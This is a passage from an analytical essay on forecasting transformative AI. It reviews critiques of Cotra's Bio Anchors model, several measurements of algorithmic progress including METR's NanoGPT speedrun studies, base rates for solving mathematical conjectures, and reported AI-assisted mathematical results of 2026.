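The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist made a different criticism, arguing that the report's many estimates obscured how few of them mattered. According to Alexander, Nostalgebraist thought the model depended mainly on the assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper. If it does, developers will eventually be able to afford enough for any method, however absurd. Nostalgebraist also complained that Cotra "spent time on the wrong things" and based her forecast of algorithmic progress on a single paper.

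Nostalgebraist's main criticism has not held up well, but the remark about algorithms turned out to be important. Developers have made their training runs larger mostly by spending more money, so the regular fall in the price of computation has mattered less than Nostalgebraist expected.

It contradicts a defense that Yudkowsky wrote for an imaginary Open Philanthropy. According to Alexander's 2022 review, the foundation answers that the model isn't very sensitive to the term for algorithmic progress. This is true over the range that Cotra considered. In the calculation above, changing the halving time from three years to two shortens the wait from about 22 years to 20. But the actual halving time was closer to eight months, which no reader would have tried without a reason to doubt the whole range. A sensitivity test can show that an input is important only if the tester varies it by as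 much as the estimate might be wrong.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, made a related criticism two years after the report. He expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed, and he thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for the price trend and algorithmic progress. Cotra's distribution for the computation required spanned more than a dozen orders of magnitude. If she had also used distributions for the growth rates, with some chance that algorithms improve threefold a year, the median might not have moved much, but early dates would have become more likely.

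### Alexander's verdict

Alexander concludes that Cotra got most of the difficult parts right, and that one bad input made her date wrong. She correctly expected AI to improve mainly through larger training runs, at a steady rate that researchers could measure. He thinks the odd biological estimates did little harm, because the highest and lowest ones roughly cancel. Keeping only the medium-horizon estimate leaves the date almost unchanged.

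This is fair to the growth forecasts, which we can compare with data. But the estimate of the computation required is still untested, because nobody has built transformative AI. Alexander supports Cotra's figure partly by citing how far AI seems to have come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go. He also points out that the corrected date matches what people now expect. Neither is a measurement of R, and Crox could lower Davidson's requirement by almost four orders of magnitude without contradicting any measurement.

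Alexander's evidence about horizons is also weaker than he suggests. He rules out the estimate based on seconds because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds and are moving through those that take hours. But Cotra's horizon describes how much experience a model needs for each training example, which doesn't limit the length of the tasks the trained model can do. She allowed that short-horizon skills might transfer to longer tasks, and several researchers had told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the compute used in training. Language models acquired most of their knowledge this way, so the short-horizon estimate of 10³² FLOP has probably gained support since 2020.

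The faster effective compute grows, the less these disagreements affect the date. At 10.7 times a year from mid-2020, it had grown by about 6.6 orders of magnitude by December 2026. If that rate continued, it would reach the short-horizon median in early 2029, the medium-horizon figure of about 10³⁵ in early 2032, the long-horizon median in early 2034, and the evolution estimate by about the end of 2037. At 3.6 times a year, the first and last of these dates would be 16 years apart instead of nine. But reaching the evolution estimate by 2037 would require another 11 orders of magnitude, and developers can't keep multiplying their spending for that long, so algorithmic progress would have to speed up to compensate.

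## Measuring progress in algorithms, from ImageNet to the NanoGPT speedrun

Cotra had only one recent measurement of algorithmic progress to work from. Researchers have since made many more, nearly all by fixing a level of performance and tracking the computation needed to reach it. If that computation halves every h months, efficiency improves by a factor of 2^(12/h) a year, or about 2.8 for a halving time of 8 months.

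### Solvers, games and images

In 2013 Grace studied algorithmic progress in six fields, including chess, Go and physics simulation. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quotes Grace's conclusion that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware and had mostly come in small steps. Grace advised readers to treat these figures as optimistic, because problems with good measures and fast progress attract the most attention. The figures also required a lot of judgment. For chess, Grace estimated how many rating points faster hardware should have added and credited software with the rest, so any error in the hardware estimate also made the software estimate wrong.

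The largest gains come from optimization. Solving Muehlhauser's linear-programming problem became about 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003, and better algorithms accounted for a factor of 43,000. Hernandez and Brown describe a broader test on 1,892 related problems, in which commercial programs doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on the same hardware. The chief executive of a company that sells such programs designed the test and analyzed the results.

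That pace didn't last. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison between programs from about 2001 and programs from 2020, in which better algorithms made linear programming only 9 times faster. That is one doubling every six years, compared with one a year for the earlier gain of 43,000 times in 15 years. The two comparisons used different test problems, and the newer programs' main achievement was solving problems that the older ones couldn't finish. Still, a forecaster who extended the earlier trend in 2003 would have been much too optimistic.

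Hernandez and Brown applied the method to neural networks. They started from AlexNet, a 2012 program for recognizing objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right answer 79.1% of the time. They trained later designs until each one matched that score and counted the operations the training took. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the computation required had halved every 16 months on average. The best design needed 22 times fewer passes through the photographs, and each pass took half the computation. At the pace of Moore's law, hardware would have improved by a factor of 11 over the same years.

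Small choices changed the result. AlexNet was very close to its final score after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30 times instead of 44. Changing the training schedule of the newer programs often made them look two to four times more efficient. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later fitted a statistical model to ImageNet results and estimated a halving time of 9 months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. The choice of task mattered even more. Hernandez and Brown found a gain of 61 times in three years in machine translation.

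Hernandez and Brown also thought that their method missed the largest gains, because it starts counting when a system first reaches the chosen score and leaves out the progress that made the score possible. They guessed that enlarging DQN, an early game-playing program, until it matched AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken a thousand times as much computation as AlphaGo needed. On this view, efficiency often improves faster before an ability first appears than afterward. R, the computing power needed for human-level AI, concerns an ability that hasn't appeared yet. Cotra therefore had reason to assume a faster rate than theirs, but she assumed a slower one.

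### Language models

Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Retraining so many would have cost too much, so they fitted a formula to the published scores. In simplified form it is:

L = A ÷ (N × e^(at))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(bt))^β

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters, D is the amount of text it learned from, and t is the year. The other letters are constants the researchers estimated from the data. The formula treats better algorithms as if they enlarged every model by one fixed percentage each year and its training text by another. From these two percentages, Ho and colleagues calculated that the computation needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

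This formula makes efficiency depend only on the date. The researchers compared about 90 versions, including some in which newer methods help large models more than small ones, and some of those predicted the data almost as well. The researchers therefore couldn't tell from the published scores whether a new method saves the same share of computation at every scale.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead ran experiments on small language models. They replaced newer components with older ones and measured how much more computation training then needed. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the standard kind of language model before 2017. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test raised the total gain to about 76-fold. The earlier study had implied a gain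 of about 22,000-fold.

Most of the missing gain appeared when they compared models of different sizes. In 2017 researchers at Google had introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. To reach a modest score, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a Transformer, but to reach a better score it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended this pattern to the typical scale of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, and got a total gain of 3,360 since 2012:

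- The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 352.
- A corrected rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more text, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributed 3.7.
- All other improvements together contributed about 2.6.

For a developer limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain from algorithms over the same period may have been about 20-fold, less than the gain from hardware.

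The figure of 3,360 is a long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the scale to which the researchers applied the results. A small error in the slope would therefore change the total greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slopes by 25% in either direction, transformers and Chinchilla scaling still supplied most of the gain, so their account of where the gain came from is more reliable than their estimate of its size.

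If these findings are right, even a correct measurement can mislead a forecaster. If developers stopped inventing things and trained the same kind of Transformer with 4.1 times more computation every year, the historical growth rate for notable models, their efficiency relative to an LSTM would still rise by about 63% a year. This is because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, and their efficiency relative to the previous year's Transformer wouldn't rise at all.

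### Better data and copying

Researchers usually attribute any improvement that more computation can't explain to algorithmic progress, but much of it may come from better training text. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, and Patel and Han (2026) tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Newer text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7.

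With both, the gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7 would have given 44. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments, where the separate gains multiplied to 21.7 but the combined gain was 7.9. A forecaster who multiplies the savings reported for individual inventions will overestimate the combined gain.

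Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, and they suspect that selecting text carefully matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from worse text. Most of their datasets were also selected from the same copy of the web. Developers can improve their selection from a fixed stock of text only up to a limit, so this part of the trend might end unless text written by AI can extend it.

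Developers can also save computation through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier model called BERT with 3% of the training computation. That 3% excludes the computation used to train BERT, so anyone who measures efficiency by that figure alone will record a gain of more than thirtyfold, even though nobody could have built DistilBERT without first training BERT.

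Copying helps explain MIRI's figures of 16 and 60 times a year, which concern catching up with the leaders. Aaron Scher, who made the estimate, took a series of scores on an index of ten tests, found the model that had reached each score with the least computation by each date, and measured how quickly that amount fell. The median across the scores was 16 times a year, and a weighted average was 60. The individual rates are very noisy. As Epoch AI points out, one score gives a rate of 30,000 times a year, and OpenAI's GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the computation, a pace that would exceed 200 million times a year if it continued. Scher's best guess was 20, with an 80% chance that the true rate was between 2 and 200.

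Even a precise estimate of how fast developers catch up to stronger models would be the wrong rate for forecasting when human-level AI will arrive, because the first developer to build it will have no stronger model to copy.

Prices show a similar gap between raw and adjusted figures. The price of using a model with a given ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. In a second 2025 study, Gundlach and other colleagues removed the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the remaining gain as a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

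### Byrnes's critique

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that three estimates that seem to be independent confirmations of one trend actually measure different things: the 8-month halving time, the price study's rate of about 3 times a year, and a guess of 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He thinks that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the core learning algorithm has become less than 10 times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year.

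He puts other advances into separate groups. Some let models handle much longer texts, and he doesn't know how to convert that into an efficiency gain. Others make better use of particular chips. Engineers have to redo that work whenever the chips change, and the gains are limited because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip. He also separates out better data, and changes that add abilities more than they save computation, such as training models to reason at length.

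Byrnes's objection to the 8-month figure follows from the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. If developers adopted the Transformer once and then only made it larger, the statistical method would still show steady algorithmic progress for years.

Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure of four times a year involves double counting. Over seven years, that rate would compound to a gain of more than 10,000 times, and even allowing for a slower start, Byrnes thinks Amodei must believe in a gain of at least 3,000 times. Suppose that a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, drops to 40% because the larger number is harder to coordinate, and then gets back to 60%. Its engineers may record a gain of 1.5 times, but an outsider who multiplies that gain by the growth in chips counts the same improvement twice.

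As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat seven years later cost $73, about 600 times less. He split this drop into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of chips and 8 from better data.

He chose those factors to fit the total, so they are weak evidence on their own, and he writes that he has no experience training language models. But Patel and Han's experiments, published seven months later, gave factors of 12 for data and 3.7 for training recipes, reasonably close to his 8 and 5. Both comparisons involve small models, where Gundlach and colleagues would also expect modest gains.

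His 30% a year is about the rate that Cotra assumed, but this doesn't show that her forecast was right, because she needed to count gains from every source, including data and reasoning. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models improved as much on some tests as they would have with ten times the training computation. A narrow definition of algorithmic progress is easier to measure but leaves out changes that may bring human-level AI closer.

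| Source | What stays fixed | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's score on ImageNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | Error in predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at about 10²² FLOP | Error in predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10¹⁶ FLOP | Error in predicting text | 2012–2023 | 1.3 |
| Patel and Han | Score on ten easy tests | 2019–2025 | 1.6 |
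| Byrnes | Performance, counting only the core algorithm | 2018–2026 | Up to 1.3 |
| MIRI | Score on an index of ten tests | 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 |

Governments get different estimates of algorithmic progress depending on what they read. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 2 to 6 per year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives 3 to 60. Compounded over five years, the lowest of these rates yields a factor of 32 and the highest nearly 800 million.

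### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides a closer view of how people make this progress. Volunteers try to train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Training ends when the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, falls to 3.28. The hardware and the target never change, and contestants publish the code for every record. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to under 2 minutes, a 33-fold speed-up.

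METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, classified the first 77 records by how original they were. Ideas that contestants imported from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, ideas they adapted made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas they invented another 1.6 times. Many useful steps were simple, and one contestant gained 30% by switching to a newly released software tool. But the contest also produced Muon, a new method of adjusting a model's parameters, which Chinese developers later used to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

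In a second study, METR (2026) estimated how much work the records took by interviewing two leading contestants and having an AI model judge the code. The whole speed-up took roughly 1,650 hours of labor, worth about $250,000 at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour. The first 18 records made training about 14 times faster in eight months, and each 1% improvement cost about $200. Once contestants had used up the known techniques, a 1% improvement took about 16 hours, or $2,500, and they needed another 15 months to make training 2.3 times faster. Extending the early trend would have meant assuming that contestants could discover new techniques as quickly as they had applied known ones.

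Contestants spent most of their hours on ideas that failed, and the size of a gain could not be predicted from the hours spent on it. One contestant looked for a promising idea for about 20 hours, then spent a few hours tuning it for a gain of 0.7%. Another tried about 30 ideas over three days, and the one that worked gave 3.1%. A third record took 5 hours and gave 1.3%.

The average was much steadier. A 1% improvement took about the same amount of work when training lasted three minutes as when it lasted a minute and a half. At that rate, halving the time takes about 1,100 hours of work. This is encouraging for forecasters, because it suggests that when many people make small improvements to a well-defined task, know-how can grow almost as regularly as hardware. But METR doubts that the relationship would hold over a wider range, and its estimates of labor are rough. For one record, the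 AI judge estimated 7 hours, while the contestant reported 40. The total also leaves out about 500 hours that one contestant spent thinking and talking about ideas in general.

METR then gave six AI models the same task. Each started from record 78, worked alone for up to five days, and could spend up to $10,000 on running itself and on experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that were confirmed on a recheck. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR also calculated the expenditure horizon, its term for the budget at which people would have made the same progress, and got at most $3,300.

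The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the models' ideas but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the others were tricks that worked only for the exact target. The dollar figure depends heavily on the estimate of human labor. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120. METR also tested the models without human partners and in an inefficient setup where experiments used most of the budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR left out newer models such as Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic presents as a major improvement. The results are therefore a baseline for older models and provide little evidence about what AI contributes to research now.

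### Does know-how follow hardware?

Shulman replied to Yudkowsky that know-how may follow hardware. If he is right, much of this measuring is unnecessary. He pointed out that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while human research had grown by only a few. He concluded that forecasters should consider computing power, human research and time, but give computing power the most attention because it has changed the most.

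The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are the best evidence for this view. In their example, computation grows 4.1 times a year and efficiency relative to an LSTM grows 1.63 times a year. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore multiplies measured efficiency by about 2.2, without any new idea. If most measured progress came from this effect, growth in computing power would already account for most of the measured growth in know-how.

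Researchers may also need large computers to recognize a good idea. The Chinchilla correction made little difference in small models, and finding it took many expensive training runs, which is probably why developers used the wrong rule until 2022. Epoch AI adds that training a model as weak as GPT-2 on human feedback, or to reason, would probably have been a waste of time. The number of researchers has grown much more slowly than computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth of research and engineering staff at about 23% a year.

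Linear programming fits the same pattern, because progress in its algorithms slowed when hardware was also improving much more slowly, by a factor of only about 20 in 19 years. But the easy improvements to the algorithms may have run out, which would have slowed progress whatever happened to hardware.

The NanoGPT contestants give the clearest evidence against Shulman's view. The two whom METR interviewed had each used only $3,000 to $4,000 of computing over all their records, often on a single chip, and one of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Muon came from this kind of cheap work and also helps large models. The evidence is limited, however, because a complete experiment in the contest takes two minutes, and a researcher can't find out on one chip whether an idea works at the scale of the largest models.

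Epoch AI observes that the leading companies' models improved during 2025 without much growth in training computation, and credits better data. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the fast progress of 2024 and 2025, concludes that abilities depend less on computation than people had believed, because companies found new kinds of training that used only a fraction of the total. But the companies' experiments may have used far more computation than before, even if their final training runs didn't.

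Past data can't easily separate these explanations, because computing power and research spending grew together over time. The most informative case would be a long period in which research continued but computing power stayed flat. The closest example is Moravec's account of 1960 to 1990, when AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS throughout and progress was disappointing, which supports Shulman's explanation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which better algorithms stop helping once developers lack the computation to use them. The paper also acknowledges that researchers with fixed hardware might learn to make much better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

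Shulman is probably right that know-how would grow more slowly if computing power stopped growing, so forecasters should not assume that algorithms will keep improving at a fixed yearly rate whatever happens to hardware. But the gains that grow with scale come from very few ideas. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to Transformers accounts for 72% of the gain in efficiency by 2023, measured in orders of magnitude. A forecaster in 2016 who predicted computing power perfectly still could not have known that somebody would publish the Transformer design the following year.

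## Waiting times for solutions to open mathematical problems

A base rate might help a forecaster predict when a new idea like the Transformer will appear, because it requires only a record of how long comparable ideas took. Mathematics has unusually good records of this kind. Each open problem has a precise statement, so it is usually clear when somebody posed it and when somebody solved it. Until recently, solutions also depended little on hardware, apart from a few computer-assisted proofs. Muehlhauser compared forecasting AI to forecasting solutions to the problems on Hilbert's list.

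### Hilbert's guess

In a lecture in the early 1920s, Hilbert guessed how long three famous problems would remain open. According to Erdős and Graham's *Old and new problems and results in combinatorial number theory*, he said roughly that probably everyone present would see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some of them (but probably not Hilbert) would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and nobody would see a proof that 2 to the power √2 is transcendental.

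The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how the prime numbers are distributed. Fermat's last theorem, which dates from about 1637, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A number is transcendental if it isn't a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

Mathematicians solved the three problems in the reverse order:

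| Problem | Who would see a proof, according to Hilbert | Year of proof | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to the power √2 | Nobody present | 1930 | Rodion Kuzmin |
| Fermat's last theorem | Some of those present | 1994 | Andrew Wiles |
| Riemann hypothesis | Everyone present | 2026 | Levent Alpöge, with the AI model Claude |

Erdős and Graham date Kuzmin's proof only to "a few years later". The proof drew on the work of Carl Ludwig Siegel, who had been in Hilbert's audience. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hilbert problems* dates Alexander Gelfond and Theodor Schneider's more general theorem, on a class of such numbers, to 1934. The date for Fermat comes from Muehlhauser's essay for MIRI, which still listed the Riemann hypothesis as open in 2013. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge, a mathematician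 at Anthropic, released his proof on November 20, 2026.

Hilbert may have been right that the youngest people at his lecture would live to see Fermat's Last Theorem proved, since a 20-year-old in the audience would have been in their early nineties when the proof was completed in 1994. Nobody who heard the lecture lived to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

One anecdote is weak evidence about mathematicians' judgment. A random ordering of three problems is exactly backward one time in six, and Erdős and Graham told the story because it was amusing. But it illustrates why difficulty is hard to judge in advance. Wiles had to develop many new tools to prove Fermat's last theorem, as Physics World notes, and nobody in the 1920s could have estimated how long inventing them would take.

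### A half-life for conjectures

A base rate relies on a count instead of this kind of judgment. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020), written for AI Impacts, reported how long conjectures stay open. The project's researchers collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was posed and when it was resolved, if it was, and updated the list in 2020.

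Averaging the waits for solved conjectures would underestimate how long conjectures take to solve, because it leaves out those still open. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures that mathematicians have proved since 1960. Four of them, proved between 1962 and 1973, had waited 8, 24, 60 and 78 years, an average of about 43. AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a statistical method that includes open conjectures. It counts a conjecture still open after 80 years as having lasted at least 80 years, without guessing when somebody will solve it.

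The result closely fits an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, so half of the conjectures are still open 117 years after somebody poses them, a quarter after 234 years, and so on. The share still open after t years is 2^(−t/117). The chance that somebody resolves a given open conjecture in the next year is therefore:

1 − 2^(−1/117) ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

If waiting times follow an exponential curve, the chance that an open conjecture will be solved in the next year never changes. A conjecture that has been open for 150 years is as likely to be solved next year as one posed yesterday.

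Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, also used Wikipedia and found a faster rate. Their sample had 144 conjectures, of which 60 had been solved by January 2012. An exponential curve with a rate of 1% a year fitted best, although other curves fitted almost as well.

| | AI Impacts | Hisano and Sornette |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 117 years | 69 years |
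| Average wait | 169 years | 100 years |
| Chance of a solution in the next year | 0.6% | 1% |
| Chance within 10 years | 6% | 10% |
| Chance within 50 years | 26% | 39% |
| Middle 80% of waits | 18 to 389 years | 11 to 230 years |

The last row shows that a base rate is little help in predicting when any single problem will be solved. Even if the half-life were exactly 117 years, a forecaster who wanted to be right 80% of the time would have to give a range of 371 years. Better data could help estimate the half-life more precisely but would not narrow that range much.

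Hilbert's three problems all fit the curve. It gives a 16% chance that mathematicians resolve a conjecture within 30 years, as they did with the one about 2 to the power √2 after Hilbert included it in his 1900 list. It gives a 12% chance that a conjecture stays open for at least 357 years, like Fermat's, and a 37% chance that one stays open for at least 167 years, like Riemann's. But a forecaster using only this curve in the 1920s would have given each problem a one-in-three chance of being resolved first. The rate is more useful for groups. We would expect mathematicians to resolve about six out of 100 open conjectures in a decade, but we wouldn't know which six.

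Hisano and Sornette were responding to an article in *New Scientist* that used 18 solved problems to estimate a 50% chance that somebody would settle P versus NP by 2024. (The problem asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.) Their own estimate was 41%. They said it allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, but a constant 1% chance each year gives the same 41% for the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. By 2012, 41 of those years had passed without a solution, and the same rate gives only an 11% chance for the remaining 12. The problem was still unsolved at the end of 2024.

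### Which problems to count

These samples consist of famous conjectures, and a conjecture can become famous because it stays unsolved for a long time. A problem solved within a few months may never get a Wikipedia entry. Hisano and Sornette's data showed signs of this bias, as it seemed to be missing many conjectures that had lasted between a few years and a few decades. Their curve fitted well only after they removed all waits shorter than 20 years. The true rate for ordinary problems is therefore probably higher than 1% a year. Bergal mentions that people may also remember an old conjecture better if somebody eventually solved it, which would bias the estimate in the other direction.

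One way to reduce these biases is to use lists that somebody wrote before anyone knew which problems would last. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counts the solutions to several such lists. From these counts we can work out the half-life that would leave the observed share unsolved at the end of 2025, before AI contributed to any of the solutions:

| List | Year | Problems | Solved by the end of 2025 | Implied half-life |
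|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Hilbert's problems | 1900 | 28 | 12 | 155 years |
| Stephen Smale's problems | 1998 | 18 | 4 | 74 years |
| Millennium Prize Problems | 2000 | 7 | 1 | 112 years |
| Ben Green's open problems | 2018 | 101 | 13 | 35 years |

METR splits Hilbert's 23 problems into 28 parts and counts nine of them as disputed, partly solved or too vague to judge. Leaving those out shortens the half-life to 87 years. The Millennium figure is based on a single solution, and a second would have reduced it to about 50 years. Green revised his list over time, so the figure for it is only approximate. Even so, the lists agree with AI Impacts' result to within a factor of about three, which is reassuring for such a crude method.

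But a factor of three matters to a forecaster, and anyone applying the rate to AI has to decide which list AI's open problems resemble. Green's list consists of working problems in a few related fields, while Hilbert and Smale chose theirs to occupy mathematicians for a century. Bergal suggests using the conjectures only to the extent that open theoretical problems in AI resemble them.

Proving a conjecture is only partly comparable to building human-level AI, because mathematicians know exactly what would count as a proof, whereas nobody has a list of the ideas that human-level AI still needs. If it needs one idea as hard as a typical famous conjecture, AI Impacts' rate gives a median wait of 117 years. If it needs three such ideas, and researchers work on all of them at once with the same chance of success on each, the median is 266 years. Both figures are probably much too high, because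 AI companies employ far more people and spend far more money than mathematicians have ever devoted to one conjecture.

### The mathematical results of 2026

In July 2026 Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial functions and had been open since 1939. According to IBM's *AI cracked the conjecture. Humans called the play*, he announced the result while watching the World Cup final. The disproof was a single counterexample, which some mathematicians considered much less impressive than a proof.

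The Riemann hypothesis still looked out of reach. In August Anthropic announced that Claude had tried to prove it, given up, and made progress on a related question instead. The hypothesis is about where a certain function equals zero, and Claude raised the known minimum share of zeros that are where the hypothesis predicts from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, saw no way to prove the hypothesis with the methods in Claude's paper.

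In September AI solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the equations of fluid motion. On October 6 OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said in the Hindustan Times article *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that he had never expected to see even the weaker version proved in his lifetime. According to newmoney's *Λύθηκε το μεγαλύτερο άλυτο μυστήριο των μαθηματικών 167 χρόνια μετά*, analysts had expected the full hypothesis to stay open until at least 2035, and in October Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, guessed that people and AI might prove it around 2050.

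Alpöge had the proof on November 15. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), so he had probably already begun when Tao made that guess. He released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day.

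At AI Impacts' rate, the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 was 0.6%. A single unlikely proof wouldn't refute the rate, because some conjecture is bound to be solved each year. Solutions to two Millennium problems in one year are harder to explain. Six of the seven problems were open in January. If each had an independent 0.6% chance of being solved in a given year, two or more would be solved in the same year about once in 2,000 years. At Hisano and Sornette's rate, this would happen about once in 700 years.

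The more likely explanation is that the search had changed. A base rate carries over to the future only if people keep searching in roughly the same way, and the old rate came from a small number of people who avoided problems that looked hopeless. Scientific American noted that most serious mathematicians would never have attempted the Riemann hypothesis because they thought it a waste of time. The long wait had reflected how few people were trying as well as how hard the problem was. In its August attempt, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other copies of itself do the checking.

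Critics raised this objection when *New Scientist* published its estimate, arguing that the number of mathematicians and their tools had changed too much for one rate to hold over centuries. Hisano and Sornette largely agreed, and warned that the process was too unstable to support a meaningful conclusion. They had in mind population growth, which is gradual. The number of conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, close to the growth rate of the world's population, so the number of mathematicians per conjecture may have stayed roughly constant. That could explain why a constant rate fitted so well before AI was used to search for solutions.

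The record of how long mathematical problems stay open is hard to use for predicting when AI will reach human level. To predict correctly in 2012 when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved, a forecaster would have needed to know when AI would become good at mathematics, which is part of what the base rate was supposed to help estimate.

### Did other kinds of discovery speed up?

METR compared the pace of discovery in mathematics, computer security and algorithms in 2026 with the pace in earlier years. It looked for a change in the overall rate, whether or not anyone credited AI with the discoveries. The study dates from August 14, before the results on fluid motion and the Riemann hypothesis.

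Disclosures of software vulnerabilities rose sharply in 2026. The developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June. For the encryption software OpenSSL, the count rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 in 2026 by early August. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly.

METR found a likely but smaller acceleration in mathematics. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July, though this is little evidence of their value. AI had helped to solve three problems from the lists METR examined, including the Jacobian conjecture, but METR called this weak evidence. It considered the Millennium problems too few to show a trend.

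Algorithms matter most for AI know-how, and METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series on algorithmic progress. On fixed hardware, the chess program Stockfish had gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 and was still improving at about that rate. Four yearly releases of Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, together made it only about 1.4 times faster. The NanoGPT speedrun included five contributions credited to AI, but they accounted for a fairly small share of its progress.

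METR found this puzzling, because researchers had reported that AI could improve algorithms cheaply. One possible reason is that people had spent far more on using AI to find security flaws. Another is that companies have good reason not to publish better ways to train models. Anthropic had also limited how much Claude Fable 5 would help outside users develop advanced language models. So the public record may understate progress in AI know-how, but it doesn't show that the sudden change in mathematics extended to the algorithms used to build AI.

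Forecasters also can't safely replace the old rate of solutions with the newest one. In August, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, quoted by METR, expected people and AI to prove at least a million conjectures by the end of 2026 and settle about 99% of current questions. By late November, Hindustan Times had reported that hundreds of long-standing problems had been solved since September, and four of the seven Millennium problems were still open.

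## Davidson's base rate for human-level AI

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) forecasts human-level AI using four groups of past cases, one of which is mathematical conjectures. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy two years before his successor to Bio Anchors. His definition of human-level AI also requires that the programs cost no more than a person doing the same work.

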